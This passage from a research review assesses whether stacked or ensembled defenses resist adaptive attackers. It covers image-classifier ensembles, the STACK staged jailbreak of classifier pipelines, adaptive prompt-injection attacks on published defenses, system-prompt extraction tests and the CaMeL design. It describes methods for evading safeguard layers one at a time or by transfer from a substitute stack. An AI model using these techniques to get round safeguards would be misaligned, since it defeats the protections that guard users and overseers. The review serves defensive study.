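| EMPIR | Each computes with a different numerical precision | 13.5% (ε = 0.1) | 1.5% (ε = 0.031) |

The two EMPIR figures use different limits, but the difference favors the defense. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so a capable attacker would also reduce the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5% or less at ε = 0.1.

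The attacks were simple and didn't exploit any differences between the ensemble's members. ADP's inventors had stopped three of their gradient attacks, all very similar, after only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times larger, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and attacking each picture three times reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back toward the original, reduced it to 0%.

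The error-correcting ensemble merged its members' answers through a calculation so unstable that the gradients were useless. Its inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which was a warning sign because a perturbation that large lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat gray, making the pictures impossible for any classifier to tell apart.

Researchers call this problem *gradient masking*. Pictures that fool the defense still exist close to the originals, but the gradients no longer lead the search program to them. Combining networks makes masking more likely, because each added component can distort the gradient. A developer who adds a component and sees robust accuracy rise may have made successful attacks rarer, or may only have made the test worse at finding them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) gives the same warning about tests at a single fixed ε, where a failed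 attack can make a model look robust. Public leaderboards still use such tests, run with a standard package of four attacks called AutoAttack.

Unlike a stack of safeguards, the ensembles vote or average, so an attacker can win without fooling every member. Tramèr and colleagues raise the possibility of an error-correcting ensemble that rejects a picture unless all its members agree, but leave open whether it would be more robust. The ensemble results are therefore weaker evidence about stacks than the three-detector experiment is, although the lesson about masking applies to both ensembles and stacks.

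### Training the members to differ

Defenders can reply that these ensembles had the wrong kind of diversity. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) based ADP on the assumption that networks would be harder to fool with a single image if they gave different probabilities to the incorrect labels. Later researchers objected that this kind of disagreement is a poor measure of whether the networks share the same weaknesses, which is what matters.

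Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, targeted the weak spots directly. During training, they take each network in turn and create pictures that look like one thing to a person but produce the internal activity of another thing in that network. They then train the other networks to label those pictures as a person would, so that the others stop relying on the features that misled the first. Yang and colleagues report that this nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between members. However, they claim robustness only against an attacker who builds the attack on some other model and transfers it. For robustness to a white-box attacker, they add adversarial training, which strengthens each network individually. This suggests that transfer is not the main reason combinations fail, because if it were, nearly eliminating it should have made the ensemble resist white-box attacks too.

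*TRS* (2021) proves that attacks must transfer between two models at a rate of at least C − k·√(1 − S), where S is the lowest similarity between the models' gradients and the constants C and k depend on each model separately. Similar gradients therefore guarantee some transfer, but attacks can also transfer between models with dissimilar gradients, because two classifiers can have nearly the same boundaries between labels while their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. To guarantee low transfer, models with dissimilar gradients must also be *smooth*, meaning that their gradients change slowly from one picture to the next.

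That guarantee covers only attacks built against one model and tried on another, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who optimizes against both. Smoothness may even help that attacker, because a direction that makes progress against both models keeps working for longer if the gradients change slowly.

*TRS* reports that its ensemble beat ADP and DVERGE under eight white-box attacks. This is encouraging, but a long list of attacks chosen by a defense's own designers can't replace testing by an outsider who tries to break it. ADP's inventors had also listed many attacks, and several turned out to be near-duplicates that failed for the same reason.

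Some designs do seem to help a little. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, agree that most ensemble defenses remain vulnerable to adaptive attack. Gagné had helped design the specialists that He and colleagues defeated. With Philippon, he rebuilt the error-correcting idea with better architectures and found it more robust to adaptive attacks than an ordinary ensemble. Adversarial training made it more robust still. *Multi-attacks* (2023) measures the added difficulty for attackers differently, by looking for one change that fools a classifier on many pictures at once. A single change could fool larger ensembles on fewer pictures, in tests of up to ten networks.

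The independence assumption still appears in recent work. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the chance of an attack fooling a majority vote falls exponentially as voters are added, if the attack fools each model independently. It suggests that this "might" hold if the models are diverse enough, and offers similar bounds for models whose failures are correlated. The related proofs concern an attack built against a single model. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail when an attacker optimizes against the vote itself.

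The evidence is no clearer in research on attacks against computer networks. *CARE* (2024) concludes that it is still unclear whether ensembles make security systems more robust. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) finds conflicting results among studies of intrusion detection programs, and notes that an ensemble may not help if its members have similar weaknesses.

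### A defense from 2024, and two corrections

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes an ensemble designed to resist an active attacker. It builds on the observation that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the network's earlier layers still largely represent a dog. The defense feeds in four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts, and takes a separate prediction from many layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions using scores from the middle of the ranking, so that one badly fooled layer can't dominate the result.

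Under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), they reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred kinds of object.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked the version whose code was public. It scored 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and they brought it down in stages:

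- A plain gradient attack with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54%.
- Attacking a copy that used a simple average in place of CrossMax, and transferring the result, reduced it to 33%.
- Averaging the gradient over the defense's random choices reduced it to 28%.
- More steps and a different loss reduced it to 11%.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax, the merging rule, during the search. CrossMax had been masking the gradients, which partly explained its apparent strength.

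These are the corrected figures. Zhang and colleagues first reported accuracy near zero, which *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced to an error in their attack program. The program attacked in rounds, and each round limited the change from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. After 20 rounds, a pixel could have changed by 160/255, twenty times the limit. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the error.

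Fort tested a stronger, unreleased version of the defense within the proper limit and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This is closer to the 14% result than it might appear, because the two sides tested different models and a result of 14% on only 100 test pictures has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Both results are far below 48%. Fort also questions what should count as a failure. He showed a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled his defense, a house altered to read as a road and a sea altered to read as a mountain. Given a short list of labels, most of the audience chose the same wrong answers as the model. If such cases are common, robust accuracy understates how well the defense works, but two pictures are too few to show whether they are.

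### Strengthening one layer instead

Zhang and colleagues name *adversarial training* as the one exception to the pattern of defenses tested only by experiment being broken. At every step of training, the developer attacks the current version of the classifier and then trains it to label the altered pictures correctly. The classifier gradually stops relying on features that small changes can flip. This makes one layer harder to fool rather than adding another.

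Adversarial training gives only partial protection. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparison implies that the best earlier models, which relied heavily on it, classified about 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 42% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly under attack at ε = 8/255. Yang and colleagues add that the method is slow, needs larger networks and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Even so, these models did far better than the ensemble, whose accuracy under attack fell to 11% and 14%.

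Another of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested provides the clearest comparison. It blends each picture with random others and averages the classifier's answers. Its inventors added it to a classifier that already had adversarial training.

| Defense (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier alone | 42.5% |
| With blending added, under the inventors' attack | About 57% |
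| With blending added, under Tramèr and colleagues' attack | 43.9% |

The added defense contributed almost nothing, and nearly all the robustness that remained came from the trained classifier underneath.

Adding a second defense to adversarial training sometimes makes a classifier less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used during training, and a second defense that masks gradients weakens that attack. The classifier then trains on weak adversarial examples and learns little from them. Tramèr and colleagues found this in many of the combined defenses they examined. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes recent work that adds adversarial training to ensembles designed for diversity.

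### Combinations that the experiments leave open

These results don't prove that every combination must fail. He and colleagues combined parts that were already weak against an adaptive attacker, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may still have merit in another form. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports similarly disappointing results for ensembles that classify several transformed copies of a picture, but those results also apply to particular designs.

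One kind of ensemble has held up. *Randomized smoothing* trains a classifier on noisy pictures, runs it on perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each new picture, and combines the predictions. It mathematically guarantees that, with high probability, no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The designer knows exactly how the noise behaves, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the predictions failing independently. The drawbacks are that each picture requires many runs and the guarantee covers only small changes.

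Keeping changes small matters less in attacks on language models, because a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an innocent prompt. The number of attempts is usually what limits the attacker, and a 60% rise in distortion gives little idea of how many more attempts a stack of language-model safeguards would require. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that language-model defenses have also broken repeatedly once attackers optimized against them, but the effort this takes has to be measured on those systems.

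## Experiments on layered safeguards for language models

The usual stack of safeguards for a language model consists of an input classifier, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, and an output classifier. Companies keep the details of their stacks private, so for *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built one from public models and attacked it.

### A stack that stopped every ready-made attack

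The guarded model was Qwen3-14B, a chat model that anyone can download. McKenzie and colleagues tried six smaller public models as classifiers, since developers want the checks to be faster and cheaper to run than the model they guard. Each classifier scores a text for harmfulness and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold.

The researchers set the thresholds so that every version of the stack refused 15% of harmless requests. They note that few products could tolerate so many false alarms, so the setting favors the defense. But some of the harmless requests came from a collection of requests that models often refuse by mistake, so the rate on ordinary requests would probably be lower.

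The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a dataset about causing harm with weapons. Its designers chose requests that a model could not fulfill without giving dangerous information. An attack on a request counted as successful only if a separate language model gave the answer the highest possible scores for being specific and convincing.

McKenzie and colleagues began with three existing attacks that take no account of the classifiers. PAP rephrases a request using persuasion techniques, ReNeLLM rewrites it and embeds it in another task, and Best-of-N makes random changes to spelling and capitalization. Each attack made many attempts at every request, and one success was enough. These were the attack success rates on ClearHarm for five of the seven setups:

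| Classifiers in the stack | PAP | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

WildGuard stopped nearly all the Best-of-N attacks but none of the ReNeLLM ones, so its miss rate depended heavily on the form of the attack. McKenzie and colleagues instructed Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, to judge harmfulness and gave it a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, a specialized safety classifier trained from the same base model. A developer who ran only these tests would have reported a 0% attack success rate for the Gemma 2 stack.

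### Breaking the stack one layer at a time

McKenzie and colleagues then tried a staged attack on the Gemma 2 stack. The attacker could not see the classifiers' scores or any model's parameters, but could tell which layer had blocked each failed request. The researchers searched for a way past each classifier in turn, kept using PAP against the model between them, and combined the solutions into one request. The attack succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests.

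The attack works because the attacker can see when a request gets past the input classifier. They can then keep the change that got it through while they work on the next layer, so the numbers of tries needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. The solutions for the two classifiers also worked across many different requests, so the attacker had to find them only once.

The search took 507 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $1,000 at the time, excluding a considerable amount spent on finding good settings. For a real attacker, the number of queries could matter more than the money. The reported settings imply roughly 260,000 queries for each of the 20 runs against the input classifier. The researchers owned the system they attacked, so they could make these queries without the risk of having an account closed.

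The results also varied from run to run. McKenzie and colleagues assembled four complete attacks from 20 runs against the input classifier and 60 against the output classifier. The 71% success rate is for the best of these attacks. The others did less well, although their parts had worked separately. In further tests with three other guarded models and a broader set of harmful requests, the success rate exceeded 30% in every case.

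The stack still gave partial protection, since PAP alone had succeeded on 99% of the requests when there were no classifiers. But the classifiers were catching little by this point. The best staged attack did almost as well against the full stack as against the bare model. Most of the remaining protection arose because the material added to fool the classifiers made the model's answers less helpful or took them off topic.

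A better attack might remove this protection. McKenzie and colleagues solved each layer with little regard for the others, and suggest that later versions could account for the interference. They also cite DualBreach, a concurrent attack that optimizes jointly against the model and a stand-in for its classifier.

### When the stack gives no clues

A developer can try to hide which layer blocked a request. To test what an attacker could still do, McKenzie and colleagues built a substitute stack whose classifiers used a different model, Qwen3, with much simpler instructions. They searched for attacks that worked on the substitute, with full access to its classifiers' scores, and then used those attacks against the Gemma 2 stack. This method succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests. It took 15 GPU-hours, or about $30, and sent the target only 40 versions of each request, which a provider would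 be less likely to notice.

The 33% figure somewhat overstates what an attacker could do without inside access. To save time, the researchers tested solutions on the target's individual classifiers and picked those that transferred best. An attacker without that access would have to test combinations on the whole stack, which would take more queries.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend several countermeasures:

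- Make all refusals look alike, for example by having the guarded model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request.
- Run every request through all the layers even after one has blocked it, so that the response time gives nothing away.
- Use safeguards that differ from any public model, for example by training them on private data, and don't release them or close relatives of them.

The first two make a staged attack harder, and the third makes transfer harder. The researchers report no tests of these measures. If the first two worked perfectly and the attacker fell back on the substitute stack, the success rate in this experiment would drop from 71% to 33%, a large improvement that still leaves a third of the requests answered. Running every layer on every request also means paying to process requests that will be blocked anyway.

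A commercial stack could be stronger or weaker than the one in this experiment. The safeguard models had at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones trained on better data might be harder to fool. The output classifier also waited for the complete answer, whereas many products *stream* the answer, showing it to the user as the model writes it. A classifier that checks a streamed answer may let the beginning of a harmful one through before it reacts, but it can detect harmful text earlier, and the attack built on the substitute stack would not have worked against it. McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in two commercial systems by attacking their layers separately, though not with exactly the same attack.

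### Twelve defenses and one claim about stacking

The same layers also guard against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

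Four of the twelve defenses were detectors that screen text for planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested them with a search program that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite the planted instructions based on earlier results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guarded model, at least 90% of the attacks succeeded against each of three detectors, and 71% succeeded against the fourth, PIGuard.

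The search program received each detector's confidence score, which a deployed system would normally hide, so these figures are probably higher than an outsider would achieve with the same effort. PIGuard was more resistant than the other detectors, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed from 74% with no defense to 39%. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether a detector like this would keep its advantage if a developer tuned it to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

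They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the search program attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of them (100%), while the program succeeded on 69%, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. The 100% figure therefore reflects the participants' combined success, which is the relevant measure for a public product if successful attackers share what they find.

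The experimental evidence on stacked defenses is less clear. Nasr and colleagues write that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, and that their attacks still work "even when multiple guardrails are combined". But they also say they evaluated each defense in isolation, and they report no figures for two detectors used together.

Nasr and colleagues come closest to testing stacked defenses in their appendix. One of the twelve defenses, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. The researchers combined it with other defenses, one at a time, and did the same with ordinary Llama 3.3. Comparing the two shows what the training added to each external defense. "Queries" is the median number needed for a first success, excluding failed attacks.

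| External layer | Success, ordinary model | Success, trained model | Queries, ordinary model | Queries, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |

Replacing the ordinary model with the trained one hardly changed the success rate, except with MELON. Successful attacks did need two to six times as many queries, but a program can send 93 queries in minutes, so the increase matters only if something limits the attacker's tries. The comparison is also a weak test of stacking, because 96% of attacks got past the trained model on its own, so adding it could not have reduced the success rate much. The comparison did not test whether two fairly strong detectors would do better together.

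MELON is designed to put the attacker's aims in conflict, which in theory makes an added layer most useful. It runs the assistant twice, once on the user's task and once on a harmless summarizing task, and raises an alarm if the second run takes any of the same actions as the first. An injection must therefore control the first run without having the same effect on the second. With ordinary Llama 3.3, the search program achieved this 76% of the time without any information about how MELON works. When given a full description, it resolved the conflict by finding injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%.

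### Learning from failed attempts

Repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to get lucky and more chances to learn. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates these two effects in a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Each of its 21 scenarios gives a model a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets or reviewing a research paper, and lets an attacker write part of the material it works with. The attacker is another language model, which gets up to 15 attempts. The defending model does not remember earlier attempts.

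| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher success rates for 15 attempts, between 8.3% and 19.0%, which the full paper revises. Success was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so the rates would probably be higher if more attempts were allowed.

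To find out why later attempts did better, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller test on three scenarios, giving attackers 15 attempts per contest. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the model's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't succeeded in none of 36. The samples are small, and the second group's true success rate could be as high as about 10%, but the gap is too large to be chance. Extra attempts helped because attackers learned from earlier ones. This fits the result from *STACK*, where information about each failure made the search possible.

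Memory can help the defender too. In a separate test, letting the defending model remember earlier attempts cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. An attacker can often start a new conversation, so a provider would have to link a user's conversations to get this benefit.

This benchmark tests single models rather than stacks, but its results are relevant to stacking because the models have different weaknesses. In one scenario, where the model must protect an earlier user's password, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 contests against Opus and 3 of 60 against Gemini. In another, where the attacker forges a message from someone in authority, attackers never succeeded against Opus but succeeded in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini. Attacks also transferred poorly between models on average. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% worked again on the same model and 12%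 on a different one.

The average transfer rate hides large differences, so it doesn't show that any two of these models would make a good pair of layers. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker who starts with the model that is harder to fool may be able to fool the other with little extra work. As with the image detectors, low transfer is also weak evidence of how a pair would hold up against an attacker who searches for something that fools both models, which nobody tried in this benchmark.

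To counter attacks that use forged authority, Jain and colleagues also added a paragraph to the instructions telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the earlier material. Successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 contests to none in the two scenarios that involve forged authority, but stayed at 18 in 45 in the password scenario. The attacker had only 15 tries, so the safeguard may not hold up against a more persistent one.

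### A filter that follows a fixed rule

The classifiers and models described so far all judge the meaning of text, and an attacker can search for wording that they misjudge. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a layer that follows a fixed rule would withstand such an attack. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

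Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off, received hidden instructions containing three secrets, such as a database access code. In each of up to 500 rounds, an attacking program sent ten messages, analyzed the replies and developed the most promising messages further. A severity score ran from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret revealed, 0.10 for the assistant's assigned name and 0.05 for each phrase copied from the instructions.

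Five of the defenses failed when used alone. These included rules telling the model to keep the secrets, markers separating the user's text from the instructions, and a two-part check on incoming messages. All five reached a severity of at least 0.9 within 277 rounds, and the weakest did so in 39. Scores stayed near zero for long stretches before the attacker suddenly broke through. One defense had a worst score of 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 after 277, so a short test would have made it look much safer than it was.

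The output filter, ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions, was the only defense that held when used alone. Deep and colleagues tested it in three 500-round runs alone and three with all the other defenses, and recorded no leaks. They count this as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.

The scoring method nearly guarantees this result, because the filter and the program that counts leaks both look for exact text from the instructions. If the model encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would let it through and the program would record no leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore shows that the filter reliably does what its code specifies, but not how often secrets got out in another form.

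A less prominent result from the same experiment is more favorable to stacking. Deep and colleagues combined the five defenses that had each failed alone, without the output filter, and only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything. The worst score was 0.10, too low for even one complete secret. The combination did not fail in 500 rounds, while the best of the five defenses had failed by round 277 on its own.

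This is good evidence that a stack can make attacks usefully harder, though how much harder is uncertain. Deep and colleagues report only one run of this combination, their count would again have missed disguised secrets, and the attacker did not try to solve the layers separately. Since the single defenses failed without warning, the combination could also fail suddenly, even after 500 rounds without a recorded failure.

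Exact filters can protect only what a developer can list in advance, such as three access codes. Nobody could list every sentence that might help someone make a nerve agent, so the output layer has to classify text by its meaning, as it did in the *STACK* experiments.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, limits what a successful injection can do, so it doesn't have to recognize the injection. It divides an assistant's work between two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the first reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps to take. The second reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information. Ordinary software then runs the program.

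Suppose a user asks the assistant to find an invoice in their email and pay it. Without seeing any email, the first model writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment. If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the second model may well be fooled, but the program has no forwarding step and the second model can't add one. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, the software treats any data that arrives through a tool as untrusted, so that data can't change which steps the assistant takes.

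The attacker can still try to change the account number. To prevent this, CaMeL labels each piece of information with where it came from and who may read it. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a set of rules and allows or denies the action. A rule might forbid payments to any account number that came from an email. That would stop the attack, but also stop the user from paying a genuine invoice sent by email.

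*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows the same strength and weakness in assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Dividing the work makes it structurally impossible for an injection to add steps to the plan. But the plan often contains choices, such as what to do if a certain message appears, and an attacker who can alter the screen can steer the assistant into a harmful choice that was already there. Rules are hard to write for these assistants because the same click may open a menu or approve a payment.

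CaMeL's labels also have gaps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and colleagues (2026) give examples in which a program skips a step because of protected information, and CaMeL fails to label what an observer could infer from the skipped step. They conclude that CaMeL offers no sound guarantee for the full range of programs that assistants write and run.

This approach also makes assistants less useful. The first model plans without seeing the material, so it can't handle requests like "do whatever my manager's email asks" unless the user gives up the protection. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their main tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They say these designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness, but give no figure for CaMeL. *PISmith* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model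 against defenses that leave the assistant free to act on what it reads, and found none in its experiments that both kept the assistant highly useful and resisted adaptive attack.

Within its limits, CaMeL is an exception to the pattern in the other experiments, because no wording an attacker finds can add a step to a finished program. However, it relies on the user being honest. It treats the user's request as trusted even when the user wants help with a weapon, so it offers no protection against misuse, and the developer has to fall back on refusal training and classifiers.

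## Measurements of how far layers fail on the same cases

To learn whether two layers fail together, a developer can test both on the same cases and compute their failure correlation φ. In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) found no earlier study that had done this for language-model safeguards, so they ran one. They attacked seven layers with a search program that adapted to each, and all fifteen pairs they could measure had a positive φ, from 0.30 to 0.75. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed revised the study, running each attack three times and adding new comparisons. The revised results support a different conclusion.

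### Three ways to measure shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that people could mean when they say layers fail together. *Request overlap* measures whether the same harmful requests get through layers that an attacker has attacked separately. The attacker uses the same list of requests on each layer but can word them differently each time. *Prompt overlap* compares layers that receive exactly the same text, as in the two-layer identity. *Assembled success* is the share of requests for which an attacker gets a harmful answer out of the whole stack.

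A high request overlap doesn't mean that any single prompt defeats both layers, since the wording that gets past one may not get past the other. Prompt overlap avoids this problem, but it covers only existing prompts, and an attacker who faces both layers will write new ones. Assembled success measures how well that attacker does with a particular attack, but it is one number for the whole stack, so a developer can't tell from it which layers are stopping attacks.

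For all three quantities, Alotaibi and Ahmed count a miss only if the guarded model then gives a harmful answer. If a prompt gets past a filter but the model refuses, the attack has failed.

The stack guarded two small open-weight models from 2023: Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak, and Llama 2, which refuses readily. It contained the filter for improbable text, the statistic on unusual characters and words, the guard model and two probes at different depths of the guarded model. It also had two layers that change the model's input. The priming prompt encourages the model to refuse. The perturbation layer makes several slightly altered copies of the prompt, gets an answer to each and returns one of the majority answers, on the theory that small alterations break a carefully tuned attack.

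The main attack was a genetic search that kept a population of prompts for each of 100 harmful requests. It recombined the sentences that framed the request and favored prompts that passed the layer and made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search tried a median of 720 prompts per request. Another language model graded the answers.

### Two attacks on an unprotected model already agree

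Some requests are easier to get a model to answer than others, so two attacks tend to succeed on the same ones even without defense layers. To measure this baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search three times against Vicuna with no layers. It succeeded on about 74% of requests, and agreement between the three pairs of runs was φ = 0.564, 0.637 and 0.658, an average of 0.620.

The fifteen pairs of layers that didn't include the guard model had a φ between 0.488 and 0.646. Five pairs were above the baseline, the highest by 0.026, but the three baseline estimates differed from each other by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that failures are more correlated between any pair of layers than between two attacks on an unprotected model.

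The layers' failures still overlap a great deal. These pairs had an average φ of 0.585, whereas independent layers would have a φ near 0. If two layers each let the attacker succeed on 74% of requests, both would fail on 55% of requests if they were independent, but on 66% with a φ of 0.585. The baseline only suggests that the cause of this overlap lies outside the particular pairing.

Pairs that included the guard model had a φ between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are weak evidence of diversity, because the guard model stopped nearly every attack and so had few failures that could correlate with another layer's.

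An earlier version of the work also had a defect that could create false correlation. A search program generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. If the program uses the same seed against two layers that never block anything, it writes the same prompts both times. The layers then appear to fail together almost perfectly, because the experiment has run one search twice. Alotaibi and Ahmed disclosed this defect and gave every search in the revision its own seed. Even without the defect, the original range of 0.30 to 0.75 would be hard to interpret, because the original version ran each attack only once and so had no baseline.

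The baseline needs several runs. On Llama 2, the first two runs agreed at 0.504 and no pair of layers exceeded that, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run gave estimates of 0.237 and 0.171, which made the comparison too noisy to use.

Most of the correlation on Vicuna comes from differences in difficulty between requests, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much in two ways:

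- Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduces the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171, which removes 71% of it.
- A statistical model in which difficulty is the only thing the layers share predicts a φ of 0.487, or 83% of what they observed.

The first estimate drops to 34% on Llama 2, and to 48% on Vicuna with a different attack, so neither figure holds generally. The correlation is still dangerous even when it can be explained, because an attacker who will accept any harmful answer can concentrate on the easy requests.

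"Difficulty" here means how hard it is to get an answer from the unprotected model, so it depends partly on the model that all seven layers guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected this shared model to make the layers fail together. They say that testing this would require changing the model while keeping the layers the same.

### Layers that agree because neither does anything

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each of the 800 final prompts from all their searches on Vicuna against every layer and against Vicuna with no layer. For some pairs of layers, φ was exactly 1, which would normally mean that the layers are completely dependent.

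The filter for improbable text and one of the probes blocked none of the 800 prompts, so the model answered as if neither layer were there. Two more layers blocked only 7 and 30. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the thresholds so that each of these layers would block about 1% of ordinary prompts, and at that setting four of the seven did almost nothing against this attack. The guard model, by contrast, blocked 786 of the 800.

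Most layers were inactive, so the attacker had nothing specific to adapt to. This also explains why attacks seemed to transfer so well. Excluding the guard model, prompts succeeded 72% of the time against the layer they were built for and 70% of the time against the others.

A layer can also block many prompts and still add little protection. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the results were almost identical with and without it (φ = 0.965), because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Its 64% block rate therefore greatly overstates the protection it added, which only a comparison with the unprotected model can show. These results come from a single run on each model, so they have no baseline of their own.

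### Attacking the assembled stack

Without attacking the whole stack, a developer can estimate its weakness by counting the requests that succeeded against every layer separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with direct attacks on the assembled stack. These are the success rates on Vicuna:

| Stack | Attack on the assembled stack | Estimate from separate attacks | Attack on the strongest layer alone |
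|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Filter and character statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Character statistic and perturbation layer | 66% | 59% | 65% |

In the last five rows, the attacker did better against the combined layers than estimated from attacks on each layer separately, by margins too large to be chance. None of the four pairs was harder to beat than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack was somewhat harder to beat than its strongest layer, but by less than half the estimated improvement. On Llama 2, it let through 6.3% of attacks, against an estimate of 1.3%.

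Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to layers interacting when combined. Their baseline suggests a simpler explanation for much of it. Each search depends partly on luck, and because the estimate requires a request to succeed in two separate searches, it counts bad luck in either one as protection. By the two-layer identity, two runs against unprotected Vicuna, each succeeding on 74% of requests with a φ of 0.62, would both succeed on only 67%. Three of the four pairs have estimates between 65% and 67%. The estimate therefore overstates protection even for layers that do nothing, and requiring success in six separate searches makes this worse.

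Interactions between layers are easier to see in the false alarms. When tested separately, the seven layers refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer refused alone. On a separate set of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, the stack refused 398 of 400. The guard model alone refused 26 of the first 100 harmless requests and kept the attacker's success rate to 3%. Adding the other six layers made the system far less usable, with no improvement in security that the experiment could detect.

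### A different attack changes which layer is strongest

The guard model's results also depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second one, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the request. It tried a median of only 24 prompts per request, a thirtieth as many as the genetic search. Here are the success rates on Vicuna with one layer at a time:

| Layer | Genetic search | Rewriting attack |
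|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation layer | 65% | 19% |
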